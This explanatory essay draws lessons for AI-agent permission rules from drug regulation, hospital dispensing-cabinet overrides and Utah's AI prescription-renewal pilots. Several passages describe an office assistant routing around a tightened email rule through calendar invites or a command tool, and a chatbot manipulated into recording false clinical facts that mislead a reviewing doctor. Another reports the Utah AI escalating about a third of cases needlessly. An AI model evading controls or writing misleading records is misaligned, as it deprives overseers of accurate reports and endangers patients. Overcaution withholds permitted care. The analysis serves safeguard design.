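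The DEA's rescheduling of hydrocodone combination products is the closest thing to an experiment in moving an item to a stricter tier, because the drug and the doctors stayed the same while the rule changed overnight. Three US health officials, Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton, compared the year after the change with the year before. Pharmacies dispensed 22% fewer hydrocodone prescriptions (a drop of 26.3 million) and 16% fewer tablets (a drop of 1.1 billion), according to Walley's 2016 summary, *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*. Lost refills made up 74% of the decline, according to The Hospitalist's *DEA’s rescheduling of hydrocodone tied to declines in prescribing*.

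Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since hydrocodone prescribing was already falling slowly. In an interview with the FDA, the drug regulator where he worked, Lurie said that after adjusting for the earlier trend, prescriptions fell 17% and tablets 13%. He attributed the drop to the new rule because it was immediate and mostly in refills. The rule applied nationwide, so no region could serve as a comparison, but his argument is still strong because a general turn against opioids is unlikely to have begun suddenly in October 2014 and affected mostly refills.

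Other opioids replaced some of the lost hydrocodone combinations. Their prescriptions rose by about 5% and their tablets by 1%. In Lurie's adjusted figures, prescriptions fell by 21 million for hydrocodone combinations and by 14 million for all opioids together, so other opioids made up roughly a third of the loss. Tablets fell by 905 million for hydrocodone combinations and by 750 million for all opioids, so other opioids made up only about a sixth.

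The replacement was larger for some patients. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* found that among older people with early-stage breast cancer, hydrocodone use fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while use of other opioids rose from around 43% to 50%. Use of tramadol, which was in the less restrictive schedule IV, rose most. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* followed 52,306 patients and found a significant rise in other opioids only among white patients who did not qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Hydrocodone use fell most among minority patients on Medicaid. The rule was the same for everyone, but some patients seem to have found a substitute more easily than others.

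Some demand may also have moved to illegal markets. After the change, online black-market sales of opioids rose in the United States but not in other countries, and sales of other drugs did not rise, according to the study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Tightened Restrictions on Legal Prescription Hydrocodone Led to Increase in Illegal Sales*. Buyers later moved towards stronger drugs such as fentanyl. The researchers said they could not rule out other causes, The Pharmaceutical Journal reports.

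Fewer tablets also don't necessarily mean less harm, since Walley points out that Jones and colleagues did not measure addiction, overdoses or how well doctors treated pain. *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling* found a modest rise in hospital visits recorded as cancer pain among people with advanced lung cancer. The rise did not appear in broader measures of pain, and the study does not establish that the rule caused it.

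A company that tightens one entry on its allowlist should expect a similar shift to less restricted actions. Suppose it starts requiring approval for emails to customers, and the number of emails drops by a third. The assistant may have begun putting the same messages into calendar invitations, which need no approval. The rule would look like a success from the email log alone, so the company has to compare activity across every customer contact channel before and after the change.

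### Larger first prescriptions

In Jones and colleagues' figures, the number of hydrocodone tablets dispensed fell by less than the number of prescriptions, which implies that the average prescription grew by about 8%. The lost refills may have been smaller than average, or doctors may have written larger prescriptions because they could no longer add a refill.

Habbouche, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery*, studied the effect of the schedule change using insurance records for 21,955 patients who had common planned operations at 75 hospitals in Michigan. After the change, the first opioid prescription grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets, and the refill rate fell by about 5 percentage points. The total over 30 days did not change significantly, but that estimate is imprecise and is compatible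 with anything from about eight fewer tablets per patient to sixteen more.

Waljee, one of the study's authors, told Michigan Medicine that the reasons were unclear, but that surgeons may have worried that patients would run out and could not easily get more. If so, the rule put more tablets in the homes of patients who would never have asked for a refill.

These results are compatible with the national ones, in which surgeons cut their hydrocodone prescriptions by 38%, more than most specialties did. The national figure counts prescriptions for one drug, whereas Habbouche and colleagues measured the amount of all opioids among patients who filled a prescription. Surgeons could have written fewer hydrocodone prescriptions, switched some patients to other opioids and made the remaining prescriptions larger.

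Rules for agents can produce the same effect when they add a burden to each action. If an employee must approve every batch of customer emails, both the employee and the assistant have a reason to send one batch of 400 instead of eight batches of 50. A wrong attachment then reaches 400 people, rather than 50, before anyone notices. A rule that limits how often an agent acts therefore also needs to cap the size of each action.

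### Smaller packs of paracetamol

Paracetamol is safe at normal doses, but an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. Many people treated after overdoses had told researchers that they acted on impulse and took what was in the house, so in September 1998 the UK government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Because the limit applied to the pack, shop staff did not have to judge a customer's state of mind.

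Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, estimated the effect in England and Wales. They fitted a line to the quarterly deaths from 1993 to September 1998, extended it to the end of 2009 and compared it with the actual deaths. They counted deaths from paracetamol alone that coroners recorded as suicide or undetermined. Deaths averaged 17 fewer per quarter than projected, a reduction of 43%, or 765 deaths over 45 quarters. The projection assumes that deaths would have kept rising for eleven years without the law. Under the more cautious assumption that they would have stayed level, the reduction was 35%.

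The main objection is that deaths from other drugs fell too. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) compared deaths from paracetamol, aspirin and antidepressants, using yearly data up to 2004. Deaths from all of these rose until 1997 and then declined, and they found no significant difference between the declines. They concluded that the fall in paracetamol deaths could be part of a wider decline in drug poisoning.

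Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the comparisons were poor. The 1998 law had also restricted aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths is, if anything, evidence that the law worked. Antidepressant deaths probably fell because doctors were switching to newer, less toxic drugs. Gunnell is not neutral, since he later worked on Hawton's study, but the point about aspirin is hard to dispute. Hawton and colleagues also adjusted their estimate for deaths from other drugs, which fell by 25% with no sudden drop in 1998, and the estimate hardly changed.

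A stronger objection is that manufacturers began to change their packs about nine months before the law took effect. When Hawton and colleagues moved the starting point to January 1998 to allow for this, deaths still declined over the following years, but there was no longer a sudden drop. Two studies in Scotland, where the same law applied, found no effect. The smaller packs probably prevented some deaths, but the figure of 765 depends heavily on a projected trend and may be far from the true number.

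Any benefit came from less severe overdoses rather than fewer of them. Hospital visits in Oxford for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards, according to *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013). Earlier work by the same group had found that people took fewer tablets per overdose.

The limit applied to each pack, and customers could buy more than one. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years after the law, in which 46% of patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the law's intention. Ireland allowed only 24 tablets in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, with one pack per purchase. Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in the size of overdoses between the two countries, because people in Ireland generally took the contents of more packs.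 Without a running total of purchases, a smaller cap mainly adds trips to the shop, though those trips may give an impulsive person time to reconsider.

### The cabinet override at Vanderbilt

Hospitals use a form of allowlist in automated dispensing cabinets, which are computer-controlled drug cupboards on wards. Normally, a nurse selects a patient and the cabinet offers only the drugs that a pharmacist has checked for that patient. An override lets the nurse choose from a much longer list without the pharmacist's check, because a patient in an emergency may not survive the wait.

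On December 26, 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked for something to calm her before a scan. The doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. A pharmacist verified the order at 2:49 p.m., and ten minutes later a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium from a medication cabinet instead, according to the federal inspection report that ZDoggMD reproduces. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and is meant for patients on a ventilator. The patient stopped breathing and died after doctors withdrew life support.

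*Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, published by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in January 2019, reports that Vaught typed "VE" under the patient's name and found nothing, because the cabinet searched by generic name and midazolam begins with M. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and chose the first result. The cabinet displayed a red box saying that the drug should have an order for immediate use, and then it opened.

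So the right drug was available by the normal route the whole time, under another name. The hospital also had a list of high-alert drugs that included paralysing agents, but it set no extra conditions for removing them by override.

Other safeguards failed. Vaught did not read the name on the vial, missed a warning on its cap and left without monitoring the patient. A jury convicted her in March 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

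Prosecutors treated the override as reckless. Vaught replied that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day because an upgrade of the hospital's records system was causing delays at the cabinets. She told the nursing board that they "couldn't get a bag of fluids for a patient without using an override", KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports. She said this patient's care had needed at least 20 overrides in three days, according to LAist. Vanderbilt did not confirm this, but other nurses testified at the trial that they could use overrides to get round delays, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

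Experts who followed the Vaught case told LAist that overrides were common at other hospitals too. Analysts for the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found 583 reports over two years in which an override of some medical technology had led to a medication error. Nobody knows how many overrides took place, so that number can't be converted into an error rate.

An override that people use twenty times in three days no longer signals an emergency. Every nurse on the ward probably knew the warning in the red box, and it would have looked the same for a bag of fluids as for a paralysing drug. Utah's emergency refill avoids this problem because it excludes the dangerous categories and covers only drugs the patient already takes.

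### What the safety bodies recommended

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that collects error reports from hospital staff, wanted hospitals to attach conditions to particular drugs. It did not call for an end to overrides, since doctors may need a paralysing drug at once to insert a breathing tube. Most of its proposals have a counterpart for the office assistant.

| Recommendation for hospitals | Counterpart for the office assistant |
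|---|---|
| Allow overrides only for a few drugs, in defined emergencies | An employee's override unlocks one named action, not every tool |
| Require a second person to confirm the patient, drug and dose | A second employee confirms the payee, account and amount |
| Make the user state the purpose, without "other" as an option | The employee enters the invoice that the payment settles |
| Review each day's overrides, and monthly totals by drug, user and ward | Someone reads each override the next day and counts them by tool |
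| Set cabinets to reject drugs that their ward may not stock | The program refuses to connect forbidden tools to the agent |

A high monthly count of overrides usually means the normal process is broken. If employees override the supplier check ten times a week, the register is probably out of date, and the company should correct it before training employees to override less often.

The institute also asked manufacturers to make nurses type five letters of a drug's name. *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (Kelman, 2022) reports at least seven further mix-ups or near misses after searches with three letters or fewer, including one involving the same two drugs. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added the five-letter search in 2020 but left it switched off by default. BD, the other, raised its minimum to three letters in 2019 and planned to move to five.

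The fix caused new problems. Staff misspelled drug names, and one nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes searching for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. The stricter check eventually led her to take the drug from an old cart that the hospital kept for power cuts and that had no check at all. She told Kelman that hospitals would do better to isolate the dangerous drugs than to make every other drug harder to find.

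### Taking a drug off the ward

Hospitals have done this with concentrated potassium chloride. Wards used to stock the concentrate so that nurses could dilute it for the many patients who need potassium. It can stop the heart if injected undiluted. After deaths in which staff had mistaken it for another drug, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, advised them in 1998 to take it off the wards. The UK's National Patient Safety Agency issued a similar alert in 2002. Patients now usually get potassium from bags that a manufacturer or pharmacy has already diluted.

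If the vial isn't on the ward, staff don't have to rely on a warning or second signature at the bedside. This is practical because the diluted bags meet nearly all of the need. A company can make the same exchange by replacing an assistant's tool for running any database query with one that looks up a single customer. If the company removed the query tool without replacing it, employees would look for a way around the rule.

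Hospitals can't remove the dangerous form of a drug from places where people need that form. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends that hospitals stop storing paralysing drugs wherever staff don't routinely use them. But the cabinet at Vanderbilt stood in a neurological intensive care unit, where staff may need such drugs, so this rule alone might not have saved the patient. The institute recommends that such units keep the drugs in a sealed box or a kit for inserting breathing tubes, where a nurse looking for a sedative would have had to break the seal to reach them.

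### Where agents differ from pharmacies

A ban on refills reduces the number of prescriptions because each new one takes some of a doctor's time. It can add to pharmacists' work too. In a small survey by Covvey, Pfalzgraf and Cohron (2015), *U.S. Pharmacist Opinions Regarding the Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*, more than three quarters of the 56 pharmacists who responded said that their workload had grown. An agent can produce a new request in seconds, so if a program grants requests automatically, requiring one for each action instead of giving a standing permission will hardly reduce the number of actions. The requirement has an effect only if each request uses up something limited, such as a budget or an employee's attention.

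The same difference weakens the case for small per-call caps. A person in a crisis may not go to a second shop, but an attacker who controls the assistant will make more calls. Software can stop this by keeping a running total, which a pharmacist can't do without seeing what a customer bought at other shops.

Substitution is likely to be worse with agents. A doctor who can't refill hydrocodone has a limited choice of other opioids, and each has its own schedule. If the company tightened the rule on the office assistant's email tool, the assistant could still send email through its command tool, unless the rule covered every way of sending email.

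Delays are also less dangerous in an office. A hospital needs an override because a few minutes' delay can kill a patient, but an invoice can usually wait until the next working day. The office assistant therefore needs no override of its own, and employees should need theirs only a few times a year. An agent that keeps a hospital's computers running faces emergencies more like the nurse's, so its operators would have to decide in advance which actions it may take when nobody answers.

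## An AI agent with a list of permitted drugs: the Utah pilots

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic, a New York health start-up, to renew a prescription. The system may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. State officials call this the first US program in which an AI system can legally take part in the medical decision to renew a prescription, according to Medical Economics (2026).

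### A contract as the outer boundary

Only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Doctronic needed an exception. It got one through a contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, the state and the company signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 to lift rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI products.

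Under the contract, the state's Division of Professional Licensing won't act against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreed terms. The usual licensing rules still apply to anything else the system might prescribe, so the contract works as an allowlist with default deny. But the contract can't block a prescription; only software or a person can do that. If Doctronic renewed an unlisted drug, the company would lose its protection, but the patient might already have taken the drug.

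Utah can't waive federal law. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think Doctronic's system falls under that authority. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

The contract's first term was 12 months, which ended in October 2026, and the state may extend it once by up to another 12.

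### The 192 drugs

The list is Schedule C of the contract. It gives each drug's generic name, its class and one or two conditions it treats, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma or depression. It includes the painkillers ibuprofen, celecoxib and ketorolac. The painkillers it leaves out are opioids such as hydrocodone, which are controlled substances. Some summaries describe the list wrongly, including Appalach AI's *Utah Lets AI Renew Prescriptions*, a vendor's blog post that counts painkillers among the excluded drugs.

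Almost every entry gives only the drug's name, with no dose, form or length of treatment. This matters for ketorolac tablets, which patients should take for no more than five days because of the risk of bleeding, while the shortest renewal is 30 days. The contract limits the number of renewals for each drug by the "accepted standard of care", so the AI or a doctor has to catch a request to renew ketorolac. The list alone would allow it, just as a list that names the office assistant's payment tool without capping the amount would allow a payment of any size.

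Entry 2 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the contract. It combines paracetamol and caffeine with butalbital, a barbiturate sedative that can cause dependence. Butalbital on its own is in schedule III, but the DEA has long exempted this headache remedy from control, so the entry seems to comply with the ban on controlled substances. However, the contract also promises a focus on drugs with "low abuse potential", and the state's web page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rules out "controlled or addictive substances". Butalbital fits neither description well. The drafters most likely checked each drug's legal status, which anyone can look up, and did not assess abuse potential separately.

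Entry 22, a cough and cold remedy, contains pseudoephedrine, which people use to make methamphetamine. The entry is probably harmless because one bottle of syrup is a poor source, but it shows that a list of drug names relies heavily on other checks.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The contract describes the path her request takes.

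| Step | What happens | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, confirms who she is | Separate institution |
| Prescription | She uploads a photo of the label or bottle, and a program reads the drug and dose and matches her name | Doctronic's software |
| Pharmacy records | The program asks Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, for her latest prescription, and a different dose or schedule sends the case to a doctor | Separate institution's records, compared by Doctronic's software |
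| Permitted drug | Lisinopril is entry 114, so the system may renew it | Contract, which the software has to apply |
| Questions | The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and tests | Doctronic's software |
| Decision | The AI recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor | Doctronic's software |
| Review | In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes out | Contract, carried out by Doctronic's doctors |
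| Pharmacy | The prescription arrives labelled as the work of an AI, and the pharmacist can send it back to a doctor | Separate institution |

The identity check prevents a patient from opening several accounts to get extra supplies. The pharmacy records make a forged label less useful, since the forger would also need a matching record at Surescripts. According to Healthesystems, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the database covers about 95% of pharmacies.

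Those records show what a pharmacy dispensed but not why a doctor stopped a drug. Suppose the patient's doctor told her last month to stop taking lisinopril because her kidneys were getting worse. The old prescription may still look active, and if she misunderstood the advice, she might answer every question honestly and still get a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges this gap in its memorandum of May 2026. Her doctor might not notice the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. However, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company sends its renewals to Surescripts, so they appear in any health record connected to that network.

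The doctors who take escalated cases all work for Doctronic, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a case sends it to them too. The pharmacist has a separate employer and licence and is still the strongest outside check, but usually has less information about the patient than the AI collected.

### Three phases of review

The contract reduces human review in stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
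2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

The signed text sets the first threshold at 250 patients across all drugs. Appalach AI mistakenly describes it as 250 renewals in each drug class, which would require 2,250 reviewed renewals across the nine classes in Schedule C. If each patient renews one prescription, the first phase will average little more than one patient per drug. Common drugs such as lisinopril will take up most of the 250 places, so a rarely prescribed drug could reach the second phase without a doctor having reviewed any renewals of it. A separate threshold for each drug, or at least for each class, would avoid this.

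Reports also differ on the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review every case. The state may have changed the plan, since the office's director can amend it in writing, though a tenfold cut in review would be a major change.

In July 2026, an Associated Press story published by ABC News reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in the first phase, which is its latest confirmed status.

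The contract lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as agreement between the AI and the doctors, but sets no score for moving to the next one. The state has said that the system must first show "consistent safety". Without a set score, the state can use its judgement, which is useful when nobody knows what to expect, but it can also decide what counts as success after it has the results.

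### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare give only percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Since the first phase covers 250 patients, the total number of cases is probably in the hundreds at most.

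Published accounts give the doctors' rate of agreement with the AI's recommended renewals as both 91% and 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first doctor agreed in 91% of these cases and wanted more information in the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the doubtful cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI in 97% of all recommended renewals.

Converted to 100 requests, the percentages give roughly these numbers:

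| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor agreed with that | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor found it overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is the better measure because nobody took a second look at the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so a second opinion could only raise the score. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of those approvals. Counting both kinds of decision, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85% of the time.

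The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, states that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't establish this, though it may be true. To measure how often doctors agree with each other, two of them would have to judge the same random sample of cases independently.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. This is mildly reassuring, but agreement shows that the AI followed normal practice (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription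 Refills*) and doesn't show what happened to patients who took the drugs for months afterwards.

The doctors judged nearly a third of the cases the AI sent them to be false blocks. The state welcomed this overcaution in a new system and said it wasn't "rushing" to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would shorten the queue for doctors, but it would also change the system after testing. The AI would then approve cases it would previously have sent to doctors, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't apply to those.

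### Corrections to the list

Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the list before the launch, and Doctronic removed several drugs on their advice. After the launch, members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards publicly questioned some of the remaining drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded in its May memorandum with proposals for four groups of drugs.

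| Drug | Use | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, interacting drugs and planned operations before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Start with 30 days, require a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, and keep current laboratory results on file |
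| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Inflammation | Never renew a short course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Most of these proposals keep the drug on the list but add conditions, which is the right response when patients need the drug but its risk depends on facts the AI can check. The laboratory results are stronger evidence than the answers to the screening questions because they don't come from the patient.

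The proposals also miss drugs with similar risks. Ticagrelor, entry 183, prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, but the memorandum adds no conditions to it. The memorandum also leaves hydrochlorothiazide unchanged, though it is closely related to chlorthalidone and can also disturb the balance of salts in the blood. Rules for a whole class of drugs, with exceptions for the safer ones, would be less likely to leave such gaps.

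The memorandum mainly discusses whether Doctronic should have to consult a patient's full health record. The office considered requiring this, but that would exclude many people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. One of its arguments is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is true of warfarin, but it is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's own demand for laboratory results from patients on apixaban and chlorthalidone.

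The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the first clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. A company that pays for its system's mistakes has a reason to keep risky drugs off the list even when the state doesn't require it.

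Utah appears to have adopted at least part of this. The State of Utah's undated slides list "one drug removed from formulary", a clarified process for "certain drugs", better access to health records and new terms on liability. They don't name the drug, but flecainide is the only one the memorandum singled out for removal. Fierce Healthcare's August figure of 191 drugs also fits the removal of one from 192. It is less certain that every proposed test and visit is now compulsory, since "clarification" could mean much less.

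### Unsafe text and misleading notes

Security researchers have got Doctronic's chatbot to produce unsafe text. The state says that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. An attacker might get the chatbot to recommend an opioid, but that wouldn't by itself produce a prescription, because the drug isn't on the permitted list and a fixed check against the list doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes.

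That is a good answer for drugs outside the list but a weaker one for drugs on it, because the reviewing doctor relies on the AI's account of the conversation. A patient might manipulate the chatbot into falsely recording that a doctor checked her blood pressure last week. The reviewing doctor could then approve a renewal that the facts would rule out. The identity check and the pharmacy records would still be correct, because they don't come from the chatbot, but nothing outside the conversation confirms her symptoms or side effects.

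Patients can lie to human doctors too, and few would bother to lie for a blood pressure tablet. The temptation is greater with a drug like butalbital, which is one more reason to take it off the list. Doctronic could also show the reviewing doctor the patient's own words and mark which facts come from outside records. Similarly, an employee who approves the office assistant's payments should see the invoice and the supplier register as well as the assistant's summary.

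### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the contract only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose and checks for side effects and new interactions, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

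The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing. Its main reason was that a doctor already reviewed every renewal in the first phase. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, that the office could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. The letter describes the renewals as being for "specific chronic conditions", although Schedule C includes cough and cold remedies.

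The state's main reason justifies only the first phase, because the board objected to renewals without a doctor's assessment and the pilot is meant to reach that point. But the board compared the AI with a careful doctor, and actual practice is often less careful. The office's memorandum describes clinics where a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions may be more thorough. The office also concedes in the memorandum that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The results so far can't show whether any gain in thoroughness outweighs the harm from missing records.

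The board had a stronger case about procedure. Before the launch, it could have questioned some of the drugs, such as flecainide, that were the subject of corrections four months after the launch. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June to support strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

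### Legion Health's narrower list

Utah's second agreement for AI prescription renewals, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as more specialised than the Doctronic agreement, and it is also more precise.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 at the start, for many conditions | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety |
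| Excluded | Controlled substances | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics |
| Reasons to escalate | Clinical complexity, conflicting information, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or a request from the patient |
| Review beforehand | First 250 patients, no required score | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
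| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no required score | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month |

Legion Health's required scores allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall far short of this standard, and its 97% would also fail. The comparison isn't exact, since the state may count a request for more information differently for the two companies. Setting the required score in advance prevents a company from arguing afterwards that a lower score was good enough.

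Specific reasons to escalate, such as pregnancy, are easier to test than "clinical complexity". An evaluator can invent a hundred patients who mention being pregnant and count how many the system refers to a doctor. But a fixed list misses anything its writers didn't anticipate, so a system of this kind probably needs both specific reasons and a general criterion.

The two lists overlap, because Schedule C includes sertraline, fluoxetine and other antidepressants of the kind Legion Health handles. A sertraline renewal therefore falls under different rules depending on which company's website the patient visits. If the stricter system passes patients to a doctor, they could try the other one, much as the office assistant might switch to a less restricted tool. The state could prevent this by attaching escalation rules to the drug, so that every company had to follow them.

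### New pilots in October 2026

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The company August AI runs the refill pilot, which covers chronic diseases. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

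Nolla Health's acne pilot allows an AI to start a treatment, which the state had forbidden Doctronic to do. The pilot has three stages of review by doctors, and prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors still have to review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had warned about this kind of growth in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, she is concerned that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at first. The state has since put her on its advisory group for AI in healthcare. The acne pilot differs somewhat from what she described, because the state approved it separately and started it with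 full review. Doctronic's plans are closer to her description. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Evidence from tablets would be of little use in judging the safety of injections, because patients can inject themselves incorrectly.

A first prescription is riskier than a renewal, even for a mild condition, because it depends on the AI's own diagnosis. A mistaken renewal, like a pharmacist's emergency refill, mostly repeats a doctor's earlier choice. For first prescriptions, the choice of permitted drugs matters more than the choice of conditions, since treatments for acne alone range from mild creams to isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

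## Warnings and hard stops: evidence from clinical decision support

Hospital software usually checks a doctor's drug orders, but in most cases it only displays a warning that the doctor can dismiss. Hospitals have recorded millions of these warnings and how staff responded. These records are good evidence on when a check should block an action and when a warning is enough.

### From an order to an alert

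Clinical decision support is software that checks each new order against the patient's record and a database of rules about interactions, allergies, doses and kidney function. For example, a rule might match when a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, because the combination makes serious bleeding much more likely. The software can respond to a match in several ways.

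| Response | What happens to the order |
|---|---|
| Silent log | It goes through, and the program records the match |
| Passive notice | It goes through, and information appears beside it or on request |
| Soft stop | A window interrupts the doctor, who can dismiss it, sometimes only after giving a reason |
| Near-hard stop | It goes through only if the doctor takes a deliberately inconvenient route, such as phoning a pharmacist |
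| Hard stop | The doctor can't place it |

A doctor accepts an alert by cancelling or changing the order, and overrides it by going ahead. Definitions vary between studies. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues) also counts an alert as a hard stop if a third party can lift it. Research on "hard stops" therefore covers both refusal and escalation.

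### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

Doctors override about four in five alerts about drug interactions. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

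Part of that range comes from the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) gives these figures from 23 earlier studies:

| Alert about | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older people | 14–57% |

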